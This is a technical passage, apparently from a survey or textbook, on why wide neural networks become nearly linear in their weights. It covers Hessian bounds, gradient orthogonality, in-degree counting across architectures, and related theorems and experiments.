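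Experiments on deeper networks also show scale and width acting together. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers to sort images of clothing into two groups. They subtracted each network's initial output, multiplied the result by $\alpha$, and varied $\alpha$ over eleven orders of magnitude at several widths. The boundary between lazy training and training in which the kernel changes was at an $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt m$. After they adjusted the test-error curves for height, the curves for different widths coincided when plotted against $\alpha\sqrt m$. A network four times as wide with half the output scale is therefore at the same point relative to the boundary.

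## How a neuron in a deep network averages out curvature

In a two-layer network, no two hidden neurons share a weight, so their curvatures are in separate blocks of the Hessian and cannot add up. Deeper networks lose this separation because all the neurons in a layer can depend on the same weights in earlier layers, and changing one of those weights may shift every neuron at once. We can instead study one neuron at a time and calculate how much curvature its pre-activation can have, given the curvature of its inputs. Repeating this calculation from the first layer to the output bounds the curvature of the whole network.

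### Three sources of curvature

Take a neuron with $m$ inputs, and let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be the pre-activations of those inputs. The neuron's own pre-activation is

$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\, \sigma(g_i).$$

The weights that affect $g$ are the neuron's own weights $w_i$ and a vector $\theta$ of all the weights earlier in the network on which the $g_i$ depend.

For a single weight, the second derivative of $\sigma(g(\theta))$ is $\sigma'(g)\, g'' + \sigma''(g)\,(g')^2$. With many weights, the same rule gives

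$$\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial \theta^2} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_i w_i\, \sigma'(g_i)\, H_i}_{\text{inherited}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_i w_i\, \sigma''(g_i)\, \nabla g_i \nabla g_i^T}_{\text{new}},$$

where $\nabla g_i$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and Hessian of $g_i$ with respect to $\theta$.

The inherited part is curvature that the inputs already had, which would remain even if $\sigma$ were a straight line. The activation functions add the new part, even when every $g_i$ is exactly linear. In a direction $u$ of length 1, the matrix $\nabla g_i \nabla g_i^T$ contributes $(u^T \nabla g_i)^2$. The activation function therefore adds curvature along the gradient of a neuron's pre-activation but none in the directions perpendicular to it.

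The neuron's own weights add a mixed part,

$$\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial w_i\, \partial \theta} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\, \sigma'(g_i)\, \nabla g_i,$$

because $w_i$ multiplies a quantity that $\theta$ can change. The own weights have no curvature among themselves, since $g$ is linear in them. The norm of the full Hessian is at most the sum of the norms of its blocks, so it is enough to bound the inherited, new and mixed parts separately. Zhu and colleagues build their proof on this recursion.

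### Random signs and the inherited part

Suppose each of the $m$ inputs has a Hessian norm of at most $\varepsilon$. Adding up the norms gives a bound of about $0.8\sqrt m\, \varepsilon$ for tanh, since the slope of tanh is at most 1 and a standard normal variable has an average absolute value of about 0.8. With 10,000 inputs, this bound would allow the curvature to grow eightyfold at every layer, and a Hessian norm of order $1/\sqrt m$ in one layer could become order 1 in the next.

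But the $w_i$ have random signs, so the matrices in the sum largely cancel. Zhu and colleagues use a standard result about fixed matrices with random normal coefficients. If $B_1, \dots, B_m$ are symmetric $d \times d$ matrices and the $w_i$ are independent standard normal numbers, then

$$P\Big( \Big\| \sum_i w_i B_i \Big\| \ge t \Big) \le 2d\, e^{-t^2/2\nu}, \qquad \nu = \Big\| \sum_i B_i^2 \Big\|.$$

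Here $B_i = \sigma'(g_i) H_i / \sqrt m$. Each $B_i^2$ has norm at most $\varepsilon^2/m$, and there are $m$ of them, so $\nu$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$. A neuron in the third hidden layer of a network of width 10,000 depends on about 100 million weights in earlier layers. With this value of $d$, the inherited part is below $7\varepsilon$ with probability 99%. The number of weights has little effect because the bound depends on it only logarithmically.

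The amount of cancellation depends on how the inputs curve. If all the $H_i$ are the same matrix, the inherited part is about as large as $\varepsilon$. If the inputs curve in unrelated directions, $\nu$ is closer to $\varepsilon^2/m$ and the inherited part shrinks with width. In general, inherited curvature is only guaranteed not to grow much from one layer to the next, so a neuron with strongly curved inputs may be strongly curved too, even if it has many inputs.

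The calculation also has to hold during training. If the neuron's own weights move a distance $R$, the inherited part grows by at most $R\sqrt\nu$, which is at most $R\varepsilon$. But the matrices $H_i$ also change when the lower weights move, and after some training they depend on the $w_i$. The probability bound assumes that they are fixed before the $w_i$ are drawn. An older proof, given at the end of this section, avoids this problem for layers of equal width.

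### Gradients that point in different directions

The sizes of the new and mixed parts depend on how far the input gradients line up. A convenient measure is

$$S = \max_{\|u\| = 1} \sum_{i=1}^m (u^T \nabla g_i)^2.$$

If the gradients are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, then $S = 1$, because a direction along one of them is perpendicular to the rest. If they are all the same vector of length 1, then $S = m$.

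If $\sigma''$ never exceeds $\beta$ in size and $\sigma'$ never exceeds 1, the formulas above give

$$\|\text{new}\| \le \frac{\beta\, \max_i |w_i|\; S}{\sqrt m}, \qquad \|\text{mixed}\| \le \sqrt{\frac{S}{m}}.$$

The largest of $m$ standard normal numbers is below $\log m$ with high probability. This bound is loose, since for $m = 10{,}000$ the largest is typically about 4 and $\log m$ is 9.2. So if $S$ stays bounded as the network widens, the new part is at most of order $\log m / \sqrt m$ and the mixed part is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$. For tanh with 10,000 inputs and $S = 1$, they are at most about 0.03 and 0.01.

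Parallel gradients give a very different result. If every $\nabla g_i$ is the same vector, the new part is that vector's outer product multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_i w_i\, \sigma''(g_i).$$

Because the terms have random signs, this factor is of order 1 for any $m$. The mixed part is also of order 1.

A simple case shows why more inputs do not help. Suppose that all $m$ inputs read from a single neuron with value $h$, so that $g_i = a_i h$ with random weights $a_i$. For fixed $a_i$, the weights below can affect

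$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_i w_i \tanh(a_i h)$$

only by changing $h$. As $m$ grows, this function of $h$ doesn't straighten out. It behaves more and more like a random smooth curve, and its second derivative at $h = 1$ has a typical size of about 0.45 whether $m$ is 100 or a million. Liu and colleagues proved in 2020 that a network with such a bottleneck keeps substantial curvature at any width.

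In an ordinary wide layer the gradients are nearly perpendicular, and the reason is again the random starting weights. Take two neurons $i$ and $j$ in the same layer, each with in-degree $m'$. Their gradients have components along their own incoming weights, and these components are exactly perpendicular because the two neurons have no incoming weights in common. The remaining components lie along the weights further down, which both neurons share. Let $a_i$ be the vector of neuron $i$'s starting weights, and let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the neurons in the layer below. The shared component of neuron $i$'s gradient is $J^T a_i / \sqrt{m'}$, so the inner product of the two shared components is

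$$\frac{1}{m'}\, a_i^T J J^T a_j.$$

Given $J$ and $a_j$, the inner product is normally distributed with mean zero, because $a_i$ is independent of both. In 2022 Liu and colleagues showed that its variance is at most $5C^2/m'$ with high probability, where $C$ bounds the norm of $JJ^T$ and does not grow with width. The inner product is therefore of order $1/\sqrt{m'}$. With 10,000 inputs to each neuron, the cosine of the angle between two gradients is typically around 0.01.

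The neuron's curvature depends on both its own in-degree, $m$, and the in-degree of its inputs, $m'$. The bounds on the new and mixed parts get their factor of $1/\sqrt m$ from the neuron's own in-degree. A large $m'$ makes the inputs' gradients differ and keeps the inherited curvature small. A neuron with a million inputs can still be far from linear if those inputs all receive their own inputs from the same two or three neurons.

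Small cosines between pairs do not guarantee a small $S$, however, because $S$ involves all $m$ gradients at once. If 10,000 gradients of length 1 have a cosine of exactly 0.01 between every pair, they all lean slightly the same way, and $S$ is about 101. The bound on the mixed part is then 0.1 instead of 0.01, and if the common cosine fell as $1/\sqrt m$, the mixed part would shrink only as $m^{-1/4}$. For independent random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the cosines are just as large but have random signs, and $S$ is only about 4.

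The appendix to the 2022 paper bounds the norm of the whole matrix of gradients, which is necessary to rule out the possibility that the gradients tend toward a common direction. An $m \times m$ matrix of standard normal entries has norm at most $3\sqrt m$ with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-m/2}$. Multiplying such bounds layer by layer bounds $S$ by a constant that does not depend on width but grows roughly ninefold with each extra layer.

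### Why the first layer is exempt

A first-layer pre-activation is $g_i = a_i^T x / \sqrt{d}$, where $x$ is the input data and $d$ is the number of inputs. For any $d$, large or small, it is linear in its weights, so $H_i$ is zero, and its gradient is $x/\sqrt d$ with respect to the neuron's own weights and zero with respect to all others. Any two first-layer neurons therefore have exactly perpendicular gradients, and $S = \|x\|^2/d$.

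A neuron in the second layer has no inherited curvature, and the new and mixed parts of its curvature are the same as in a two-layer network. Sharing starts in the third layer, because two second-layer neurons can depend on the same first-layer weights. A small in-degree can do harm from that layer on.

Large in-degrees are sufficient for the gradients to point in different directions, but they are not necessary. For example, if each second-layer neuron takes input from only one first-layer neuron, and no two take input from the same one, then the second-layer neurons share no weights. A third-layer neuron that sums over many of them is therefore nearly linear, like the combined model of 10,000 small networks in the previous section.

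### Induction by layers

Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a proof by induction over the layers. The base case is the first layer, which is exactly linear. The induction hypothesis is that, as the widths of the earlier layers go to infinity, all the pre-activations in layer $l$ become linear within a ball of fixed radius around the starting weights.

If $g_i$ is linear, the weight settings at which it takes a given value form a hyperplane, and the hyperplanes for different values are parallel. The neuron's output $\sigma(g_i)$ has the same hyperplanes, provided $\sigma$ never takes the same value twice, which is true of tanh but not of ReLU. The activation function makes the neuron nonlinear, but its value still changes only along one fixed direction $n_i$, perpendicular to the hyperplanes, and its Hessian is a multiple of $n_i n_i^T$.

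The directions $n_i$ for different neurons in the layer are perpendicular in the limit, by the argument about random starting weights. We can therefore rotate the coordinate system so that each $n_i$ lies along its own axis. Each neuron then depends on only one coordinate, which no other neuron in the layer depends on.

With two neurons and two weights, for example, let

$$p = 0.6\,\theta_1 + 0.8\,\theta_2, \qquad q = -0.8\,\theta_1 + 0.6\,\theta_2,$$

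and consider the model $\sigma(p) + \sigma(q)$. Both neurons depend on both weights, and the Hessian in $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ has off-diagonal entries $0.48\,(\sigma''(p) - \sigma''(q))$. In the coordinates $p$ and $q$, the off-diagonal entries vanish and the two neurons have nothing in common. A rotation changes neither the distance that the weights move nor the spectral norm, so a bound in the new coordinates is also a bound in the old ones.

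Layer $l+1$ now looks like a two-layer network. If the weights below move from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$, a distance of at most $R$, the squared movements along the perpendicular directions $n_i$ add up to at most $R^2$. With its own weights fixed, a neuron in layer $l+1$ has a Taylor remainder of at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2\sqrt{m_l}}\, \max_i |w_i| \sum_i \big( (\theta - \theta_0)^T n_i \big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\beta R^2}{2 \sqrt{m_l}}\, \max_i |w_i|,$$

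where $m_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $\beta$ now bounds the curvature of each $\sigma(g_i)$ as a function of the weights. (The theorem as printed has $R$ where the derivation gives $R^2$.) Training the neuron's own weights as well adds a mixed term of at most $R^2\sqrt C/\sqrt{m_l}$. Both go to zero as $m_l$ grows, so layer $l+1$ is linear in the limit and the induction can continue.

The proof takes the widths to infinity one after another, as Jacot and colleagues did, so all the earlier layers are already infinitely wide when $m_l$ starts to grow. The inherited curvature is then exactly zero and the gradients are exactly perpendicular, so small errors do not accumulate from layer to layer and the gradients cannot share a common direction. But the induction gives no rate for a real network, whose layers all have finite and often similar widths. It is best read as an explanation of the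 mechanism, and the finite-width bounds come from other results.

The theorems in *Weak Correlations as the Underlying Principle for Linearization of Gradient-Based Learning Systems* (2024) state, more generally, that a model behaves linearly over any fixed number of training steps if and only if its derivatives are weakly correlated. In wide networks, these correlations typically fall as one over the square root of the width. Hessian bounds do not show that a model which trains linearly must have weakly correlated derivatives.

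### Measuring the angles

Liu and colleagues also checked the angles in four-layer fully connected networks trained on 20 images of airplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, using gradient descent on all the images at once. For each image and each pair of neurons in the same layer, they computed the cosine between the gradients of the two pre-activations, then averaged the absolute values. The average fell steadily towards zero as the layers widened.

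This agrees with the theory, but an average over pairs cannot distinguish small cosines that are harmlessly scattered from those that arise because all the vectors lean slightly in the same direction. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products, which is exactly $S$, would be more informative to report.

A second experiment varied the width of the middle layer, the bottleneck, in a network with three hidden layers. The other two layers had 1,000 neurons each. The average absolute cosine between neurons in the bottleneck also fell towards zero as it widened, which Liu and colleagues took as further support for their theorem.

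That reading is doubtful. At the starting weights, the cosine between two bottleneck neurons depends on the width of the layer below them, which was always 1,000. It should be around $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$ or less whether the bottleneck has 5 neurons or 500. The trend therefore probably comes from training, perhaps because each neuron has to change more when there are fewer. According to the theory, a narrow bottleneck aligns the gradients of neurons in the next layer, but the experiment did not measure those gradients.

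### A bound for the whole network at once

Two years before the induction proof, Liu and colleagues had already bounded the Hessian of a deep network with all its layers growing together. Instead of following one neuron, they treated each layer as a unit. Suppose that a layer has $m$ neurons whose values have second-derivative matrices $T_1, \dots, T_m$. The (2,2,1)-norm of the whole collection is

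$$\|T\|_{2,2,1} = \max_{\|x\| = \|z\| = 1} \sum_{k=1}^m |x^T T_k\, z|.$$

It adds up the curvature of all the neurons along one pair of directions, so it plays the same role as $S$. It stays moderate when the neurons curve in different directions and can be of order $m$ when they all curve in the same one. Its use comes from the inequality

$$\Big\| \sum_k v_k T_k \Big\| \le \|T\|_{2,2,1}\, \max_k |v_k|.$$

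If $v_k$ is the sensitivity of the output to neuron $k$, the left side is the curvature that this layer contributes to the output. This curvature is small if no single neuron has much influence, as in the two-layer network.

By the chain rule, the second derivative of the output with respect to any two weights below the output layer is a sum over layers. Each term contains the second derivative of one layer, the first derivatives that lead up to it, and the sensitivity of the output to that layer. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, bounding all the terms gives

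$$\|H\| \le C_1\, Q_{2,2,1}\, Q_\infty + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt m}\, Q_L.$$

$Q_\infty$ is the largest sensitivity of the output to any one hidden neuron. $Q_{2,2,1}$ is the largest (2,2,1)-norm of any layer's second derivatives, combined with the first derivatives that multiply it. $Q_L$ is the largest norm of the first derivative of a layer with respect to its own weights. The term containing $Q_L$ covers the mixed part at the output neuron.

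For fully connected layers of equal width, $Q_{2,2,1}$ and $Q_L$ do not grow with $m$. For example, the curvature of one layer as a function of the values in the layer below has a (2,2,1)-norm of at most $\beta \|W\|^2/m$, where $W$ is the weight matrix between them. Since $\|W\|$ starts below $3\sqrt m$, this is at most about $9\beta$, or 6.9 for tanh. If all the rows of $W$ were the same random vector, $\|W\|$ would be about $m$, and the bound would grow in proportion to $m$.

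The proof must still show that $Q_\infty$ is small throughout the ball. At the initial weights, every sensitivity is of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. The proof then works down from the output, bounding how far the vector of sensitivities can move in Euclidean distance when the weights move by $R$.

In the last hidden layer, the vector of sensitivities is the output weights divided by $\sqrt m$, so it moves by at most $R/\sqrt m$. Moving down one layer multiplies this vector by the slopes of the activation functions and by a weight matrix. The change in the matrix contributes order $R/\sqrt m$. The slopes of a whole layer change by a total distance of order 1, but each change multiplies a sensitivity of order $1/\sqrt m$, so their effect is also of order $1/\sqrt m$. The vector therefore moves by only order $1/\sqrt m$ in every layer, and no single entry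 can move further than the whole vector.

This step deals with the dependence between the $H_i$ and the $w_i$. Once the starting weights satisfy a few conditions, the bound holds at every point of the ball simultaneously, including any that training reaches. So $\|H\|$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, for any fixed $R$ and depth.

The constants are another matter. Liu and colleagues give

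$$C_1 = L\,(L^2 \lambda^{2L} + L \lambda^L + 1),$$

where $\lambda$ bounds how much a layer can amplify a change in its input. With tanh and the bound $3\sqrt m$ on the weight matrices, $\lambda$ is about 3. Three hidden layers then give $C_1 = 19{,}929$, and $C_1/\sqrt m$ falls below 1 only when each layer has about 400 million neurons. The theorem establishes how curvature scales with width, but it cannot certify that a particular network is close to linear.

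Later work has improved the dependence on depth. *Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations* (2022) follows the same analysis and reaches a bound of $c_H/\sqrt m$, where $c_H$ is of order $\text{poly}(L)\,(1 + \gamma^{2L})$ and $\gamma$ depends mainly on the scale of the starting weights. The constant $c_H$ grows only polynomially with depth if $\gamma$ is at most 1, but still grows exponentially if $\gamma$ is larger.

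*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves another bound that holds throughout a neighbourhood of the starting weights. It limits how far each layer's values, and the matrices that carry sensitivities back through the network, can move. When a layer's values are scaled so that their length does not grow with $m$, they move by at most a constant times the total change in the weight matrices divided by $\sqrt m$. This constant can also grow exponentially with depth.

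The (2,2,1)-norm works well when the layers have similar widths. But when some neurons have far more inputs than others, the norm grows with the largest in-degree and the bound becomes trivial. Zhu and colleagues therefore returned to the neuron-by-neuron recursion, where each neuron's factor of one over the square root of its in-degree offsets the number of terms in its own sum.

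## Counting in-degrees in any feedforward network

The neuron-by-neuron calculation does not require regular layers of equal size. Zhu and colleagues therefore used it to prove a theorem about the transition to linearity in feedforward networks with any pattern of connections. Applying the theorem to a particular network mostly involves counting in-degrees.

### A network as a graph

In the theorem, a network is a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each point is a neuron and each arrow carries one trainable weight. Points without incoming arrows are the inputs, and points without outgoing arrows are the outputs. Because there are no loops, we can compute each neuron after all the neurons it depends on. Each neuron follows the same rule as before, though activation functions may differ between neurons. The output neurons have no activation function,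 since a nonlinear one would bring the curvature back.

The following network has two inputs, 16 weights and no regular structure.

| Neuron | Receives input from | In-degree | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $x_1, x_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ | $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | $x_1, a, b$ | 3 | 2 |
| $d$ | $a, b$ | 2 | 2 |
| $e$ | $x_2, a, c, d$ | 4 | 3 |
| output | $b, c, d, e$ | 4 | 4 |

A neuron's layer is the length of the longest path that leads to it from an input. This definition puts everything that feeds into a neuron in an earlier layer, which is necessary for a proof by induction, and the first layer contains only neurons that receive only raw data. If we used the shortest path instead, neuron $c$ would be in layer 1 beside $a$ and $b$ because it receives $x_1$ directly, even though it depends on both of them.

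The width here is $m = 2$, the in-degree of neuron $d$. Neuron $b$ has in-degree 1, but it doesn't count because it is in the first layer. An extra arrow from $x_1$ to $d$ would raise the width to 3.

The output receives inputs from $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$, so its in-degree is 4. In a fully connected network, its in-degree would be the size of the previous layer, which is 1 here because layer 3 contains only $e$.

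### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose the output neurons are in layer $L$, so that a network with two hidden layers has $L = 3$. For any fixed radius $R$, with high probability over the starting weights, every point of the ball satisfies

$$\|H\| = O\!\left( \frac{(\log m + R)^{L^2}}{\sqrt m} \right).$$

The constant in the $O$ does not depend on $m$. The probability of failure falls faster than any power of $1/m$. The bound holds for each output neuron separately and extends to a network with several outputs as long as their number stays bounded.

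The same bound, with $\ell^2$ in place of $L^2$, holds for the pre-activation (the weighted sum before the activation function) of every neuron in layer $\ell$. The theorem applies directly because each pre-activation is the output of the smaller network that leads to it. So in a wide network, every hidden neuron's pre-activation is also nearly linear in the weights below it, although the neuron's value after the activation function generally is not.

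The theorem assumes that the input values are bounded, the number of layers is fixed as $m$ grows, the activation functions are smooth, and no in-degree is larger than a fixed power of $m$.

Smoothness here means that the first and second derivatives of each activation function are bounded. The paper's stated assumption bounds how fast these derivatives change, but its proof uses bounds on their size. Tanh is smooth in this sense, but ReLU is not because it has a kink at zero. Zhu and colleagues still expect their main claims to hold for ReLU, since a smooth function can approximate ReLU as closely as needed.

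They are probably right that wide ReLU networks become linear, but the rate can be slower than for smooth activations, because a closer smooth approximation to ReLU has a larger second derivative near the kink. In the two-layer network with fixed output weights, about $0.8\,\varepsilon m$ hidden neurons start within $\varepsilon$ of the kink. Pushing the half with positive output weights across the kink takes a total distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon^3 m}$. If $\varepsilon$ is of order $m^{-1/3}$, this distance is of order 1, and the network departs from its first-order approximation by an amount of order $m^{-1/6}$. In the worst case, making a ReLU network ten times closer to linear therefore takes a million times as many neurons, compared with a hundred times as many for tanh.

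The limit on the largest in-degree excludes only in-degrees that grow exponentially with $m$, so a network of width 1,000 may contain neurons with a million inputs, or a billion. Zhu and colleagues believe that even this restriction comes from their method of proof and not from the networks.

### How each in-degree cancels its own divisor

Earlier proofs fail when in-degrees differ widely, as in a tanh network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer and a million in the second. Each second-layer neuron receives input from all 1,000 first-layer neurons, and the output neuron sums over all the second-layer neurons. The network's width is 1,000, but the output neuron's in-degree is a million, the square of the width.

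The curvature that the second layer's activation functions add to the output depends on $S$, which measures how closely the gradients of the million pre-activations align. When in-degrees are equal, $S$ stays bounded. Here the million gradients share only the weights of 1,000 first-layer neurons. Their components along those weights therefore lie in about 1,000 directions, so $S$ is about 1,000.

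The largest of a million standard normal numbers is about 4.9, so the earlier bound on the added curvature, $\beta \max_i |w_i|\, S/\sqrt n$ for $n$ inputs, is $0.77 \times 4.9 \times 1000/1000$, or nearly 4. The (2,2,1)-norm that Liu and colleagues used in 2020 gives the same figure, since the norm of the second layer is about 770 and the output's largest sensitivity to any one neuron is about 0.005. As the network widens, this bound does not shrink if the second layer's width is the square of the first's, and it grows if the second layer's width is the cube of the first's.

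Both calculations are wasteful because they treat the million contributions as if they all had the same sign. The output weights $w_i$ are random, so most of the contributions cancel. A sum of fixed matrices with independent normal coefficients is called a matrix Gaussian series, and the tail bound that controls the inherited curvature of a neuron applies to any such series. Zhu and colleagues apply it to the added curvature as well. The quantity that matters is then

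$$\nu = \frac{1}{n} \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma''(g_i)^2\, \|\nabla g_i\|^2\, \nabla g_i \nabla g_i^T \Big\| \;\le\; \beta^2 \max_i \|\nabla g_i\|^2\, \frac{S}{n}.$$

In the example, the gradients have length about 1 and $S/n$ is about 0.001, so $\sqrt\nu$ is about 0.024. The output depends on about a billion weights, and for that many the tail bound puts the added curvature below about 0.18 with 99% probability, compared with the earlier figure of 4.

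In general, $S$ is at most of order 1 or $n/m$, whichever is larger, apart from logarithmic factors. Dividing by $n$ leaves at most $1/m$, which depends on the smallest in-degree in the network but not on the neuron's own. The output neuron in the example has a million inputs, but the guarantee for it is no better than if it had 1,000. A neuron's own in-degree also drops out of the bound on inherited curvature.

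The tail bound is also why the largest in-degree must be limited. It contains a factor of about $\sqrt{2 \log d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights that the neuron depends on. If $d$ grew like $e^m$, this factor would be of order $\sqrt m$ and would cancel the entire gain from width. Only weights below the neuron count towards $d$, so a layer may contain any number of neurons, even exponentially many, as long as each has a moderate in-degree.

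One step of the printed proof is incomplete. The theorem states a bound at every point of the ball, but the tail bound does not account for the dependence that training creates between matrices and coefficients. The 2020 proof by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem only when layer widths are similar. The result for unequal in-degrees is very likely true, but the proof here needs a further argument.

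### The bound and the experiment

The theorem gives the right rate but extremely pessimistic numbers. With the hidden constant set to 1, $L = 3$ and $R = 1$, the bound at $m = 4{,}096$ is

$$\frac{(8.32 + 1)^9}{64} \approx 8 \text{ million}.$$

The formula's value does not fall below 1 until $m$ is near $10^{34}$. Even with a single hidden layer ($L = 2$), it is about 109 at $m = 10{,}000$, whereas the direct calculation for a tanh network of that kind gave at most 0.018.

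Much of the excess comes from the exponent. Each layer in the proof multiplies the bound by a few factors of $\log m + R$. The $\log m$ makes the chance of failure tiny, and the $R$ allows for movement of the weights. Counting these factors through the induction gives an exponent of at most $2(L-1)$, which is rounded up to $L^2$ for convenience. For $L = 3$, using an exponent of 4 instead of 9 reduces the bound at $m = 4{,}096$ from 8 million to about 118. The reduced bound falls below 1 near $m = 3 \times 10^{11}$, still far beyond any real network. A designer can use the theorem to see which in-degrees matter and how the curvature scales with them, but not to determine whether a given network is wide enough.

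To see what happens at ordinary widths, Zhu and colleagues trained an irregular network. They started from a three-layer DenseNet, an architecture in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, and removed every connection with probability one half. They trained it by gradient descent on ten CIFAR-10 images from two classes, at widths 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 4,096. At each width they recorded the largest relative change in the kernel during training,

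$$\max_t \frac{\|K_t - K_0\|}{\|K_0\|},$$

and averaged it over five runs. The loss converged at every width, and the kernel change closely followed $1/\sqrt m$. Over that range of widths, $1/\sqrt m$ falls by a factor of about 45.

This is good evidence that the true curvature is far smaller than the theorem's enormous prefactor allows, but weaker evidence for what is new in the theorem. Removing half the connections at random leaves the in-degrees in a layer nearly equal. A neuron with 4,096 possible inputs keeps 2,048, give or take about 32, so the experiment did not test a network like the one above, with in-degrees of a thousand and a million. It also measured the kernel along a single training path, with only ten examples to fit, whereas the theorem concerns the Hessian everywhere in a ball.

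### What to count in standard architectures

For a **fully connected** network, the count gives the size of the smallest hidden layer, as before.

In a **DenseNet**, the in-degree is the total size of all earlier layers, including the input. Suppose a DenseNet takes a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers) and has two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. The second hidden layer has in-degree 3,584 and the output has in-degree 4,096, so the width is 3,584. A fully connected network with the same layers has width 512.

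The larger number can mislead, because most of it consists of raw pixels. With only three neurons in each hidden layer, the DenseNet would still have width 3,075. It would indeed be nearly linear in its weights, but for a dull reason. Each hidden neuron reaches the output through a factor of about 0.018, so the output is mostly a weighted sum of pixels, and the network is close to linear in its input too. When a high in-degree comes from the data, it is worth counting the hidden neurons separately. (The widths in the experiment must count them in some such way, since a DenseNet that also passes every pixel to its later layers could not have width 2.)

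In a sparse network, a neuron's in-degree is the number of incoming connections that remain. The theorem covers random removal before training, since this just leaves another graph, but not dropout, which removes a different random set at every training step. When few connections remain, the smallest in-degree can be well below the average. If a layer has 4,096 neurons with 4,096 possible inputs each, and 99% of the connections are removed, the average in-degree is about 41, but the smallest is likely to be about 20. A few such neurons do no harm in an otherwise wide network.

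A **residual** network adds an earlier neuron's value to a later neuron's output through a skip connection with no trainable weight. Such connections do not count towards the in-degree. They add two sums to the Hessian recursion, but both have the same form as the existing sums, and Zhu and colleagues show that the bound keeps the same order. A skip connection with a trainable weight is an ordinary arrow in the graph, so it counts towards the in-degree.

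A **convolutional** network slides a small filter across an image and uses the same weights at every position. Each neuron's in-degree is the number of channels in the previous layer multiplied by the number of positions in the filter's window. With 64 channels and a 3-by-3 window, the in-degree is 576.

Weight sharing matters because two neurons that use the same filter at different positions depend on the same weights, so their gradients need not be perpendicular. This can multiply $S$ by up to the number of positions, which is 1,024 for a 32-by-32 image. The theorem still holds if the number of positions that share a filter does not grow with $m$, since sharing then affects only the constant. But that constant can be large, so a convolutional network may need to be much wider than a fully connected one to be as close to linear.

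The in-degree grows with both the number of channels and the window size, but adding channels adds filters with independent random weights, while enlarging the window adds inputs from the same filters at other positions. A network with one channel and a window of 576 positions has the same in-degree as the example above, but all 576 inputs depend on a single filter. If the window grows while the number of channels stays fixed, more inputs share each filter, and the theorem no longer applies. The number of channels is therefore the factor to increase to make a convolutional network more linear.

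### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Leaving out the scaling factors, one layer computes

$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + U x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the item at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state. The network feeds back into itself, but for a sequence of fixed length we can draw a separate copy of the hidden neurons for each step, which removes the loop. Each hidden neuron then has in-degree $n$ plus the number of features in $x_t$, where $n$ is the size of the hidden state.

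Every copy uses the same matrix $W$. In a convolutional network, neurons that share weights are in the same layer, but in the unrolled recurrent network they are in successive layers, so $W$ multiplies values that it helped to produce. The matrix Gaussian series argument then fails even at the starting weights, because the random coefficients are no longer independent of the matrices they multiply. Proofs that widen one layer at a time also fail, since a single matrix cannot be infinitely wide at one step and finite at the next. In 2022 Zhu and colleagues stated only that they expected recurrent networks to become linear, citing evidence about the kernel.

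That evidence came from Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel*. They state that, with high probability, the kernel matrix on the training data changes by at most order $1/\sqrt n$ throughout training. The weight vector moves a distance of order 1, as in a fully connected network. The theorem assumes the NTK parameterisation, gradient flow with a bounded learning rate, and a limiting kernel with no zero eigenvalue on the training data. It bounds the kernel's change only along the training path, not throughout a ball around the starting weights.

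Alemohammad and colleagues also show that, for inputs of equal length, the limiting kernel is the same whether the network reuses $W$ at every step or has a fresh random matrix for each one. The gradient with respect to a shared $W$ is a sum of contributions from all the steps, so the kernel contains products of contributions from different steps as well as from the same step. In the wide limit, the products from different steps vanish. In simulations with sequences of five items, the kernels of both kinds of network approached the same limit as the hidden state grew. Sharing weights may still change how quickly a finite network approaches that limit.

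### Tensor Programs

Yang and Littwin (2021) developed a more general method in *Tensor Programs IIb* and proved that the kernel stays constant during training for almost every standard architecture in the infinite-width limit. They regard earlier derivations of the kernel for recurrent and attention networks, including the recurrent one above, as informal.

A Tensor Program is a list of instructions that builds up vectors of length $n$. One kind of instruction multiplies a vector by a random matrix or its transpose. Another applies a function to each entry of one or more vectors. A third, which transformers require, takes the average of a vector's entries. These instructions can express fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and residual networks, batch normalisation and attention, with weights shared in any pattern.

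Yang and Littwin write all of training as one long program, including every forward pass, backward pass and update. As $n$ grows, the entries of each vector in the program behave like independent draws from one distribution, so following these distributions is enough to follow the network.

The hardest part is keeping track of how a matrix interacts with its own transpose. A training step sends error signals backwards through $W^T$, and the next forward pass sends the resulting changes through $W$. Suppose that the entries of $W$ have variance $1/n$. Then entry $i$ of $W W^T x$ is

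$$x_i \sum_j W_{ij}^2 + \sum_{k \ne i} x_k \sum_j W_{ij} W_{kj}.$$

The first sum tends to 1, and the second term becomes random noise about as large as a typical entry of $x$, so the result is the original signal $x_i$ plus noise. Treating $W$ and $W^T$ as independent would leave only the noise, and would wrongly imply that training the layers below $W$ has no effect on the output. The same method works for recurrent networks, where $W$ is applied to its own earlier results.

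The theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. In the limit, a step on example $x_t$ changes the output at any input $x$ by

$$-K(x, x_t)\, \mathcal{L}_t',$$

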